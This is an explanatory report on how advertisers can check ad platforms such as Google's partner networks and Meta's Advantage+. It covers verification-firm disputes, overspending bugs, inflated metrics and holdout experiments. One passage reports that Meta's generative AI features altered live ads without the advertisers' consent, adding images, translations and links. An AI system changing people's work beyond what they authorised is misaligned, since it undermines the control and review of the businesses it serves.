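Google's *Search Partner Network (SPN) Announcements* records the later changes. In April 2025, Google let advertisers apply block lists compiled by DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Zefr, three ad-verification companies with access to the whole network. In August 2025, it extended the site list to ordinary Search, Shopping and App campaigns, again with impressions only. In February 2026, it stopped showing ads on parked domains altogether, more than two years after Adalytics counted about 21,000 such domains.

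Google still argues that the network is worth buying. In December 2025 it said that advertisers who spent at least 5% of their budget there typically got 11% more conversions under some bidding strategies. But it measured this only in campaigns that weren't short of budget, where almost any new source of customers should raise the total. A florist with a fixed budget can't tell from this figure whether the partner sites are a better use of its money than Google's own search pages.

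### The dispute over YouTube's partner sites

Adalytics had raised a similar problem with video five months earlier, in June 2023. Advertisers who bought skippable YouTube ads could also have them shown on outside sites and apps, which Google calls video partners. Adalytics' *Did Google mislead advertisers about TrueView skippable in-stream ads* alleged that many of these ads played automatically, without sound, or where viewers couldn't see them. One infrastructure company had spent only about 16% of its budget for these ads on YouTube itself. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Tubefilter (2023), reported that placements on partner sites broke Google's standards about 80% of the time.

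Renaud (2023), replying for Google in *Transparency and brand safety on Google Video Partners*, called the 80% figure "utterly false" and attributed it to biased sampling. Renaud cited the video ad firm Pixability, which found that 11% of its clients' ads ran on partner sites, and IAS, which put the share at 21% for campaigns that used both YouTube and partner sites. ISBA, the UK advertisers' trade body, noted in *Summarising the Adalytics report on Google Video Partner Skippable in-stream ad inventory* (2023) that IAS's statement implied that fewer than 10% of advertisers had shares as high as Adalytics reported.

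These figures are consistent with the infrastructure company's experience, since a few advertisers can have most of their ads on partner sites while the average advertiser has few. But the figures show that the company's experience wasn't typical.

Google's evidence on quality is less convincing. It cited findings by DoubleVerify and IAS that 93% of partner ads were viewable, meaning people could see them on the screen. But a silent ad that autoplays in the corner of a page can be viewable and still not be what the advertiser thought it was buying. DoubleVerify also found that only 78% of the ads were audible.

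### Testing the firms that check for bots

In March 2025, Adalytics also examined the work of DoubleVerify and IAS, two verification firms that Google had relied on for independent evidence. Advertisers pay these firms to check, among other things, whether people or bots see their ads. The firms can check before the purchase, so that the advertiser avoids bidding on a bot, or afterward. The later check uses code that runs where the ad appears (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining post-bid verification*).

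Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* draws on records from three bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes, such as archiving pages. Two of them had supplied the archives for the company's search partner study. Every visit in the records came from a bot, so every ad in them had been served to a bot. Adalytics found ads from thousands of brands, including the US Navy, whose ads carried code that referred to a DoubleVerify charge for avoiding bots.

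It also found some of IAS's own verdicts in the records. An IAS tool for publishers had labeled bots as valid human visitors in 17% of the visits where they openly identified themselves and 77% of those where they didn't.

The 17% rate is a share of impressions from self-identified bots, not of all impressions, so it doesn't measure how much money was wasted. If these bots make up 1% of an advertiser's impressions, a tool that misses 17% of them would count bots as people in 0.17% of all impressions. If they make up 20%, the figure would be 3.4%. Records that contain only bots can't show their actual share of impressions, and Adalytics said its study made no claim about scale or about who was at fault.

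DoubleVerify (2025) replied that it had reviewed all 115 examples in the report. It found no trace of its measurement in 62 of them, and in the rest it had detected every bot for which it still held full data. More than 90% of the examples came from a bot that doesn't identify itself, although Adalytics had presented the report as a study of bots that do. DoubleVerify's main objection was that advertisers don't pay for these impressions, because it removes them from the billable count after the ad runs.

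The Media Rating Council, an industry body that accredits ad measurement, supported much of this in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). It requires firms to filter out bots after an ad runs, not before. The council worries that if firms filter earlier, a fraudster who is refused an ad will learn that the bot has been spotted and can adjust it. The firms that run the auctions make the final decision, and they can ignore a correct warning from a verification firm.

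But the council's argument is weak for bots that identify themselves, as the council partly concedes. Auction companies can use a published list to block these bots, with little risk of helping fraudsters. The council also hadn't checked each of Adalytics's examples, doesn't audit bills, and hadn't accredited the IAS tool that produced the 17% and 77% figures.

Buyers and industry insiders were more critical. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* quotes a bot detection specialist who called the results "a detection failure". A former IAS employee claimed to have seen the company run its detection code on only half of traffic. A brand executive pointed out that advertisers pay the fee on every impression. IAS disputed the report as well.

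The remaining dispute is therefore about whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots. Adalytics says its clients' logs and invoices suggested they had, but those records are private. DoubleVerify says its process prevents such charges. An advertiser could settle the question for its own account by matching bot visits in its logs with its invoices and any later credits, but some advertisers can't get logs that detailed.

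### Who pays the auditors

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, and in April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland, Theodore Chuang, let most of the case proceed. At this stage the judge had to assume that DoubleVerify's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't decide whether the report was accurate.

Adalytics argued that its report never implied that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for particular bot impressions, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. But the report opens by saying that invoices suggested advertisers had paid for bot impressions, and Chuang thought readers could fairly connect this with DoubleVerify. The report's many caveats didn't help because none specifically ruled out that reading. Adalytics also allegedly sent drafts to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment, which counted against it, according to a legal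 blog's summary, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor* (2026).

The false advertising claim depends on two facts about Adalytics's business: it sells a service that competes with DoubleVerify's, and its website said it publishes research partly to attract clients. Chuang held that a report criticizing a competitor could count as advertising, although DoubleVerify will have to prove the commercial motive. An auditor with nothing to sell would face less risk from such a claim but would need another source of money.

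DoubleVerify dismisses Adalytics's studies as "customer-funded" and promotional. Adalytics does benefit from alarming findings, which is a reason to check how it chose its examples. But few advertisers would keep paying for a filter they thought had failed, so verification firms have an incentive to report good results. DoubleVerify and IAS also sell tools to the publishers whose pages they check, and they need the cooperation of Google and other vendors to measure ads on those companies' systems.

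Adalytics also no longer works only with advertisers. *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 BidSwitch, which connects buyers and sellers of ad space, offered its suppliers free Adalytics audits. BidSwitch earns money by passing on the ad space that Adalytics would audit. The audits are optional, so the suppliers with the most to hide can decline them.

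## Meta's automated campaigns and its own measurements

Adalytics could look for Google's ads by visiting public websites. Meta shows most of its ads inside Facebook and Instagram, where everyone sees a different feed, so outsiders can collect much less. Advertisers on Meta know what they paid and what they sold, but depend on Meta for almost all information about what happened in between.

### What an Advantage+ campaign decides

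Advantage+ is Meta's name for settings that let its automated systems make choices for the advertiser, and for campaigns that use enough of those settings. In *Explaining Advantage+*, Rijo (2026) writes that the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country, and some images, videos and text. Meta's system decides who sees which version of the ad, where, and at what price. Meta launched the first of these campaigns for online shops in August 2022. Apple had cut off much of the data Meta had been using to follow people from an ad to a purchase, and Meta began predicting what it could no longer observe.

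Advertisers once chose between a manual campaign and an automated one. In May 2025 Meta began merging the two, as Mahon (2025) announced in *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App*. A campaign now counts as "Advantage+ on" if it meets three conditions, which Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* sets out:

- The campaign has a single budget, which Meta divides among its ad sets (groups of ads that share an audience).
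- In at least one ad set, Meta is free to look beyond the audience the advertiser describes.
- The campaign doesn't exclude any of the places where Meta can show ads.

If the florist excludes one placement from its campaign, the indicator switches off, even though the other two settings can stay on. The indicator stays on if the florist instead excludes that placement for its whole account. Mahon describes "on" as "an optimal level of automation", so a florist with a good reason to avoid a placement may feel pressure to restore it.

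Advertisers can still set firm limits on location and minimum age. Jon Loomer's *Does Meta’s Advantage+ Campaign Setup Impact Targeting Control?* adds that advertisers using the automated audience setting could also fix the language and exclude people on a list. Gender, interests and the rest of the age range were only suggestions. Advertisers can still cap their cost per result or set a minimum return on ad spend. Meta is retiring a simpler control, a cap on the share of the budget that goes to existing customers. Rijo writes that the new structure has no equivalent, but Meta's instructions describe a workaround in which advertisers put existing customers in their own ad set with a spending limit.

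Meta itself produced the evidence it cites that automation works. At the 2022 launch, it cited 15 tests in which a purchase cost 12% less than in advertisers' usual campaigns. In 2024, its finance chief cited a study showing 22% higher return on ad spend for US advertisers. That figure counts all sales credited to the ads, including any that would have happened without them.

### What the reports break down

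Meta shows advertisers more about where their ads run than Google did for years. An advertiser can see separate results for Facebook, Instagram and the outside apps where Meta places ads, and for positions within them, such as the Instagram feed. Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns*, updated in June 2026, also lists breakdowns by age, gender, country, region, device and hour of the day.

Most of the gaps are in conversion data. Meta doesn't report purchases on an advertiser's own website by region or hour. The florist can see that it spent $300 in Ohio and $300 in Texas, but not which state's ads brought the orders. The florist's delivery addresses show where the buyers live, but not which of them saw an ad.

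Since August 2026, some accounts have had to opt in to a few breakdowns, including device and how often each person saw an ad, or request them through a slower type of report. For some of these breakdowns, advertisers get data only from the time they opt in, so they could lack the history they need when they first suspect a problem.

Meta labels all breakdown values as estimates. Meta's *Ad Insights* says that estimated metrics give "directional insights" into outcomes that are hard to measure precisely, and that other metrics are still in development and may change. Meta advises caution in comparing the metrics in development over time, which makes them less reliable for the most natural way an advertiser would notice a change in the system.

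The breakdown by audience segment may be the most useful one for judging the total. According to Jon Loomer's *8 Essential Breakdowns to Use in Meta Ads Manager*, Meta's system looks for the people most likely to act, and often starts with those who have visited the advertiser's site or bought from it. Existing customers can lift a campaign's ROAS above break-even, as searches for the advertiser's own name can in Performance Max, even when ads to new people lose money. This breakdown shows existing customers and new people separately. The split is only as accurate as the customer list the florist gives Meta, since a past buyer missing from the list counts as new.

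Meta added two kinds of detail to its ad reporting in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds individual performance data for ad creative*, reports that advertisers can now see results for each image, video and piece of text. The new view leaves out ads that Meta may show as a carousel or collection, and some conversions, such as donations. Rijo (2026), in *Meta Ads Manager gains 7 product-level metrics for catalog campaigns*, describes new figures for each product, including spending and the orders credited to ads. Meta hadn't documented how it counts these figures.

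### Letting Meta make the ad

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to automate ads completely by the end of 2026. According to exchange4media's summary of the plan, *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026* (2025), a business would supply a product picture and a budget, and Meta would produce the images, video and text and choose the audience.

Meta has since released many of the parts. Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta announced a suite it called "end-to-end", for which advertisers supply context and guidance. Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) describes tools from October that build a campaign through conversation, find an audience from a plain description and turn still pictures into video. Advertisers can therefore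 delegate nearly every step, but according to the September account of Advantage+, they still chose the goal, budget and country and supplied the assets.

Some advertisers have found Meta altering their ads without being asked, so they couldn't be sure what their own ads looked like. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had switched on a generative AI feature, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). The agency Exverus found translated text, extra links and generated images in its clients' ads, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. It took down live ads to remove these changes.

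Meta then proposed terms that made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself turns on. Earlier wording had made advertisers responsible when they chose to use the tools, according to Adweek's reporting, as summarized in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). It is reasonable to hold a business responsible for an ad it has reviewed and approved, but much less reasonable to hold it responsible for a change the vendor made after the review without pointing it out.

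*Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that Meta has paused its updated terms, which were most recently due on November 20. Meta's current ad terms let it crawl advertisers' websites, including to train its AI. Its current business terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the advertiser's fees for the past year.

### Budgets gone in a couple of hours

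On Valentine's Day 2024, RC Williams, co-founder of the agency 1-800-D2C, checked on two clients' Advantage+ campaigns. Meta had spent about 75% of each client's daily budget in under a couple of hours, according to The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024). The ads had brought in almost no revenue, and the price per thousand impressions, normally below $28, had risen to about $250. At that price, a $1,000 budget buys about 4,000 impressions, compared with about 36,000 at $28.

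Williams noticed because he happened to look. Many advertisers wouldn't have looked, since Meta promoted the product as "set it and forget it". Even a florist who did look might have thought the holiday was the cause.

Williams said that the overspending recurred for weeks and that the system did not keep to the cost caps he had set. His agency stopped using Advantage+ in early April and went back to manual campaigns, which took an extra 10 to 20 minutes to set up. Other buyers described similar trouble in Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024). At the supplement company Obvi, a campaign that normally spent about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour. Harry Delmege, who runs marketing at an agency, saw a fashion campaign switch from younger people on Instagram to people over 65 on Facebook. He never found out whether this was a bug or the system's choice.

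Meta admitted to a bug on February 14 and apologized, but Williams said it never explained what had happened. In April, Meta said it had fixed "a few technical issues" and that its system was working as expected for "the vast majority of advertisers". Complaints from a handful of buyers can't show how common the problem was. But Meta and the buyers may both be right, because a system with millions of customers can work for the vast majority and still fail tens of thousands of them.

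Pooled data can settle part of this, as it did in April 2023, when a bug concentrated ads in the morning hours, so that many advertisers bid against one another at once. Of the 3,000 advertisers in the analytics firm Varos's data, about 36% paid at least double the usual price per impression and another third saw significant increases, according to MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch*. A single advertiser can't trace such a jump to its cause, but if a thousand unrelated businesses see it on the same morning, Meta is almost certainly the cause.

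Refunds were slow and uncertain. 1-800-D2C got its money back almost a month after Valentine's Day, and only after Williams had tried several times to reach someone. Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’*, apparently about the same outage, reports an expected wait of four to eight weeks, with no guarantee of payment. It quotes a marketer who had lost $6,000 and received about $80 in credit, and whose claim was still open.

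To get a refund after the 2023 bug, advertisers had to prove their losses. Meta asked them for records of their normal spending and returns going back weeks, AdExchanger reported. It turned down one shop owner who sent only the amount she had lost. Meta had some reason to ask, because ads that cost too much may still have led to sales. But it had the hourly spending and prices for every affected account and could have calculated the excess itself. According to Bloomberg, as cited in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, refunds typically covered only a small part of the loss, and Meta didn't explain how it calculated them. A refund of ad spending also wouldn't replace the orders a florist missed on its busiest day.

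Most of the buyers kept advertising on Meta. David Herrmann, a consultant, estimated his clients' possible losses from a June 2024 glitch at $300,000 to $400,000. He told Marketing Brew that for that level of spending "there's no other place to go but Meta".

### The video average that was too high

An advertiser can check its spending against its budget, but it has no such benchmark for a number that only Meta can calculate. In September 2016, it emerged that Facebook (now Meta) had been miscalculating one such number for about two years.

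The number was the average time people spent watching a video. Facebook defined it as total viewing time divided by everyone who played the video, but its software divided by only those who had watched for at least three seconds. Suppose ten people play the florist's video. Six watch for 1 second and four watch for 10 seconds:

true average = (6 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 4.6 seconds

reported average = (6 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 4 = 11.5 seconds

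The reported average, 11.5 seconds, is two and a half times the true one and longer than anyone watched. If the video lasted 10 seconds, the florist might have noticed that the average was longer than the video, but 11.5 seconds would have looked normal for a one-minute video.

Facebook told the ad-buying company Publicis that the error had probably inflated the average by 60% to 80%. Advertisers sued. In 2018, citing internal documents, they alleged that the true range was 150% to 900% and that Facebook had known about the problem for more than a year before disclosing it.

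The two ranges are less contradictory than they look. The size of the error depends only on the share of viewers who reach three seconds:

| Viewers who watch at least 3 seconds | Inflation of the average |
|---|---|
| 63% | 60% |
| 56% | 80% |
| 40% | 150% |
| 10% | 900% |

Videos play automatically in a Facebook feed, and many people scroll past, so a share of 10% is plausible for a dull ad. Facebook's range could describe a typical video and the plaintiffs' range the worse ones. The public record doesn't show which range was more accurate for most advertisers, because Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million to end the case without admitting wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in 2020.

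Facebook responded that the error didn't affect bills, which is true in the sense that advertisers didn't pay according to average viewing time. But they used the average to decide whether video ads on Facebook were worth buying, and an advertiser that believed people watched for 11.5 seconds would probably have bought more of them.

### Potential reach

Another lawsuit concerns "potential reach", Facebook's estimate of how many people an ad could reach. Advertisers saw this estimate when they described their audience, before they spent anything. In 2017 an analyst, Brian Wieser, compared the estimates with census figures. Facebook told US advertisers they could reach 41 million people aged 18 to 24, when the country had about 31 million.

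Visitors from abroad and people who lie about their age could explain part of the difference. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta*, which began in 2018, advertisers allege a simpler cause, which is that Meta said it was counting people when it was counting accounts, including duplicates and fakes. If 10,000 people in the florist's town have 13,000 accounts, the florist sees an audience 30% larger than the real one. The plaintiffs allege that Meta inflated audiences by as much as 400%, and that this led advertisers to spend more and pay higher prices.

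Court filings quote an email in which a Meta product manager called the resulting income "revenue we should have never made". Meta replied that the plaintiffs had picked documents to fit their story. It also said that potential reach was only an estimate, that it had explained how it calculated the figure, and that advertisers paid for impressions and clicks, not potential reach. The email shows that at least one employee thought the number was wrong and that it mattered for revenue. It doesn't establish fraud, which also requires proof that Meta meant to deceive its customers.

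The main rulings concern whether advertisers can sue as a group, and none found that Meta had deceived anyone. In March 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, two to one, that advertisers could seek damages together because Meta had told all of them that the number counted people. The dissenting judge thought the degree of inflation varied too much between advertisers for a single case. The majority sent the question of whether the group could seek an order changing Meta's practices back to the trial court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal, which left the damages claim for the trial court as well.

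In 2021 Meta replaced potential reach with an "estimated audience size", which it shows as a range. The range makes the uncertainty clearer, but it doesn't help advertisers check the estimate. Wieser's comparison worked because the census counts 18- to 24-year-olds, but the florist has no similar count of nearby people who like gardening.

### The claim about Shops ads

In August 2025 Adweek reported that Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, had filed a complaint with an employment tribunal in London. Purkayastha had worked on Shops ads, which lead to stores inside Facebook and Instagram, and alleged that Meta had overstated the ads' returns by 17% to 19%.

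One alleged cause was that Meta counted shipping and taxes as sales for these ads but not for its other ads. Suppose the florist sells a $60 bouquet with $6 of shipping and $5 of tax. Counting all $71 raises the reported sale by 18%, although the florist keeps none of the tax and probably spends the $6 on delivery. If Meta counts these amounts for one kind of ad but not another, the first looks 18% better even when both produce the same sales, and an advertiser comparing them will shift money toward it.

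Purkayastha also alleged that Meta quietly subsidized Shops ads in its auctions, which would make them look cheaper than they were. The florist could check whether Meta's sales figures include tax and shipping by comparing them with its own receipts, but it can't see a subsidy. If Meta later withdrew one, the florist's costs would rise and it wouldn't be able to see why.

Meta said the allegations about its advertising were without merit and that it was defending the case. The tribunal may never rule on the returns, because under UK law a whistleblower who reasonably believed that the disclosure showed wrongdoing can win a claim of unfair treatment even if the belief was mistaken. Advertisers would need an audit of the calculation to know whether the 17% to 19% figure is right.

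### What the Media Rating Council checks

After the video error and several smaller ones, Facebook agreed in 2017 to an audit by the Media Rating Council. In 2018 the council accredited the company's count of ad impressions on Facebook and Instagram.

The audit process lets outsiders see parts of the system that advertisers can't. An independent accounting firm examines how the audited company collects its data, removes bots and calculates the result, and tests whether the company follows both the council's standards and its own published definitions. The company pays for the audit. A committee of council members, including advertisers, agencies and media companies, then reviews the confidential report and advises on accreditation.

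An audit like this is well suited to catching the 2016 error, because the metric's calculation didn't match its definition. But accreditation covers only the metrics that a company submits. Accrediting an impression count doesn't verify average viewing time, potential reach or ROAS, and it doesn't show whether the ads caused any sales. Holdout experiments can test whether they did, though Meta runs many of those on its own platform too.

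The standards are also modest. Under the council's general rule, a display ad counts as viewable once half of it has been on the screen for one second, so someone who scrolls slowly past the florist's ad can count as having had a chance to see it.

Advertisers gained a common definition and some assurance that Meta applied it. They still can't check the count for their own campaigns, because they didn't get the auditors' report or the underlying records. The council also doesn't set or review ad prices. Meta may well have counted impressions correctly on Valentine's Day, when Williams's clients paid about $250 per thousand.

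## Experiments that test results without seeing inside the system

A holdout experiment can show an advertiser whether its ads cause sales, even if the advertiser never learns how the vendor's system works or sees its bids, prices and placements. The experiment compares sales with and without the ads, which requires knowing only who could have seen the ads and what people bought.

### From credited sales to incremental sales

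Take a chain of florists that spends $50,000 on an automated campaign. The vendor credits the campaign with $400,000 of sales, a reported return of 8. But the chain ran the ads only in randomly chosen test regions. Before the campaign, those regions together sold 1.5 times as much as the rest. During the campaign, the regions without ads sold $600,000, so the chain would have expected $900,000 in the test regions. They sold $1,000,000:

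incremental sales = $1,000,000 − $900,000 = $100,000

incremental return = $100,000 / $50,000 = 2

The vendor may have followed its attribution rules perfectly, but most of the buyers it credited to the ads would apparently have bought flowers anyway. If the chain keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before ad costs, the report implies a profit of $110,000, while the experiment implies a loss of $10,000.

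The vendor's count can also be too low. It may miss someone who sees an ad and then buys in a shop, but the chain's own sales records for that region include the purchase.

The $900,000 is only an estimate, since a snowstorm or a local festival can move one region's sales and not another's. The chain can measure this noise by applying the same method to past months without a test. If the estimate typically misses by $40,000 (the standard error), the 95% range for incremental sales is $100,000 plus or minus 1.96 × $40,000, or about $22,000 to $178,000, which puts the return between about 0.4 and 3.6.

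The chain has learned that its ads bring in some sales and that the reported return of 8 is far too high. It still doesn't know whether the campaign is profitable, because the break-even return of 2.5 is inside the range. It would need a test about ten times as large, with $500,000 of ads, to tell a return of 2 from one of 2.5.

### Why records are a poor substitute

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't would be cheaper than running an experiment, but it can mislead because the groups may differ in other ways. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an invented jewelry seller. Among people who saw no ad, 0.02% bought the jewelry, compared with 0.9% of those who saw an ad without clicking and 2.8% of those who clicked. The seller's team concludes that the ads work and that clicks drive sales.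 It then discovers that almost everyone who saw no ad was a man, while most people who saw the ads were women. The people who clicked were also far more likely to belong to the seller's loyalty club.

The system had shown the ads to likely buyers, as it was designed to do. This comparison becomes more misleading as the system gets better at finding them.

The bias can easily be much larger than the effect of the ad. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, consider an ad that costs half a cent per person and earns $30 for each extra sale, so it breaks even if it wins over one person in 6,000. They calculate that a 10% higher purchase probability among the targeted people would be 600 times as large as that effect. This is true only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which would be a large difference. But even if 2.2% of the targeted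 people would have bought anyway, compared with 2.0% of the others, the gap is 12 times the effect of the ad.

Statisticians try to remove the bias by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Researchers from Northwestern University and Facebook tested several such methods against 15 Facebook experiments covering 500 million user observations. According to INFORMS's *How measurable is online advertising?* (2019), the methods mostly overstated the effect of the ads but sometimes understated it substantially, so an advertiser couldn't correct the error with a standard discount. In half of the studies, every method got the increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three, according to a later summary by Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023).

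Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments from 2019 and 2020. Moakler worked at Meta, which gave the team more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The researchers set aside each experiment's holdout group and tried to recover its result from the remaining records. One method matched people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, a newer machine-learning method, also predicted who would buy. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the rate at which people took an action.

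| Action | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding it to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the median from the better method was nearly five times the median from the experiments. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Who sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, and platforms typically don't store those details for later analysis. Advertisers usually have much less data than this team had, so they would probably do no better.

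This limits what better reports could achieve. An advertiser with all the data in this study would have known far more about the people who saw its ads, but could still have badly overestimated how many sales the ads caused.

### What eBay learned by stopping its ads

eBay ran the best-known experiments by an advertiser. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes several on the company's own search ads.

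In 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines for searches that included its name, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. It kept 99.5% of the traffic because people clicked its free listing instead, so nearly all the visits it had been paying for would have happened without the ads.

Ads on searches that didn't include the name "eBay" were a harder test, because people making those searches might have gone elsewhere. For 60 days eBay stopped these ads on Google in regions that supplied about 30% of its US traffic, and sales there barely changed. The estimated return on investment was −63%, meaning each dollar of ads brought back about 37 cents of profit. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was a small loss. A conventional analysis of the same company's data had estimated a return above 1,600%.

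The ads won some new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, whose purchases the ads didn't affect.

eBay's result doesn't show that a florist's search ads are worthless. Most Americans already knew eBay, and its free listings often appeared near the top of the results. A new shop whose free listing is on the third page can't rely on it to replace the customers its ads brought in, and a rival might advertise on the shop's name. eBay also measured only short-term sales, so it could have missed customers who would have left over several years.

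### Why small advertisers often get no answer

eBay had millions of customers to compare. Lewis and Rao show how quickly the method fails with fewer. They analyzed 25 experiments by large US retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads in total. Both authors did much of the work at Yahoo, a seller of advertising that had little to gain from the conclusion.

Their typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. The retailer kept half of each sale as profit before ad costs, so to earn a 25% return on the campaign it needed an extra 35 cents of sales per person. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The retailer had to detect 35 cents against that background. With *N* people in each group, the expected difference, measured in standard errors, is:

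√(*N* / 2) × (0.35 / 75)

With a million people in each group, this comes to 3.3, which is enough to show that the ads had some effect. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 1, and the retailer would find no significant effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign succeeded.

A retailer also wants to know whether the ads were worth their cost, and finding out takes far more data. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could do so for a 10% return, and the median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to do so. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median 95% confidence interval was over 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign with a measured return of 20% might really have lost 30% or earned 70%.

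Facebook's larger tests had the same difficulty. Gordon and colleagues included only experiments with at least a million people eligible for ads, and only outcomes with at least 5,000 conversions among them. Even so, about 40% of the results for final steps, such as purchases, were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Lewis and Rao caution that their figures may not apply to small firms or new products. A small shop has fewer regular customers whose purchases add noise, so its ads may cause a much larger percentage increase, but it also has few orders to count. Suppose the florist withheld its ads from a random half of its town, and got 50 orders a month from the half with ads and 40 from the other half. That 25% increase is far above the typical 5% on Facebook, but chance alone produces differences of around nine or ten orders a month, so the florist would learn almost nothing about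 whether its ads work.

After a year, the florist would have 600 orders against 480. If the ads cost $300 a month and the average order is $60, the incremental return is 2, with a 95% range of about 0.9 to 3.1. The florist would know that its ads bring in orders, but not whether the return reaches its break-even point of 2.5. By then, the vendor would probably have changed the bidding system several times.

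The florist could get a clearer answer by spending more per person during the test. Lewis and Rao found that one retailer's results became much more precise when it roughly tripled its spending per person. But the return usually falls as the budget rises, so the florist might reject a campaign that would be profitable at its normal budget.

### Who runs the test

The florist can't withhold ads from half of a town by itself, because it doesn't control who sees them. It would need the vendor to run the test. Meta's version, a lift test, works as follows:

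1. Meta randomly puts each person in the advertiser's audience in a test group or a control group.
2. It enters the ad in auctions for both groups in the usual way.
3. If the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta shows the runner-up's ad instead.
4. It compares the conversions of everyone in the two groups for whom the ad entered an auction, whether or not they saw it.

The comparison includes everyone in the test group, even the many people who never see the ad. Leaving them out would bias the result, because people who see ads differ from people who don't. Meta can adjust afterward for those who didn't see the ad. If 1.2% of the test group and 0.8% of the control group buy, the difference is 0.4 percentage points. If only half of the test group saw the ad, it raised the purchase rate among those people by 0.8 points.

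The random split appears to work. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups in 3,204 lift tests from spring 2025 on demographics, activity and the numbers Meta uses to describe each user for ad targeting. Only 0.16% of the differences were larger than a common threshold for a meaningful gap. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. Outsiders can't repeat the check because advertisers don't get this data.

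A fair split also doesn't guarantee a correct result. In November 2020 Facebook disclosed a bug that had given advertisers wrong conversion figures from its experiments for about a year. Gordon and colleagues avoided the bug by taking their data from an earlier stage of Facebook's measurement. An ordinary advertiser couldn't have done that, so an experiment it ran to check Facebook's reports would have produced another wrong figure from Facebook.

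In a regional test, the advertiser chooses the regions, turns off its ads in some of them and counts sales from its own records. It relies on the vendor only to keep the ads out of the excluded regions. The result is less precise than a test on individuals because it compares a few dozen regions instead of millions of people, and a florist with one shop may have no second region to compare. People also travel between regions, and if some customers from the excluded regions see the ads while commuting, their purchases shrink the measured difference.

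If the chain of florists switches off an automated campaign in half of its regions without reducing the budget, the system may spend all of the money in the other half. The chain would then measure the return on twice its usual spending there. Other campaigns also affect the result. If the chain stops Performance Max in a region but keeps an ordinary search campaign running, the search campaign may pick up some of the same customers. The test then measures what Performance Max adds to the search campaign. That is the right number for deciding whether to keep both, but it will be lower than the return on Performance Max alone.

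### When the system picks a different audience for each ad

Vendors also offer A/B tests, which compare two ads or two settings rather than comparing advertising with no advertising. Many advertisers use these tests to learn which message works better, but the results may not show which one does.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain a problem called divergent delivery. The vendor randomly decides who is eligible for each ad, but its system then picks the people in each group who seem most likely to respond to it. A landscaper might test one ad about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. The system could show the first mainly to people who like crafts and decor and the second mainly to people who comment on nature photos. If the second ad wins, the landscaper can't tell whether people preferred its message or whether nature lovers would have liked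 either ad.

The better ad can even lose. In this invented test, the florist shows each ad to 1,000 people:

| | Saw ad A | Ordered | Saw ad B | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular flower buyers | 200 | 20 (10%) | 700 | 56 (8%) |
| Everyone else | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 1,000 | 59 (5.9%) |

Ad A works better on both kinds of people, but B does better overall because the system showed it to more regular buyers. The florist sees only the overall results in the last row.

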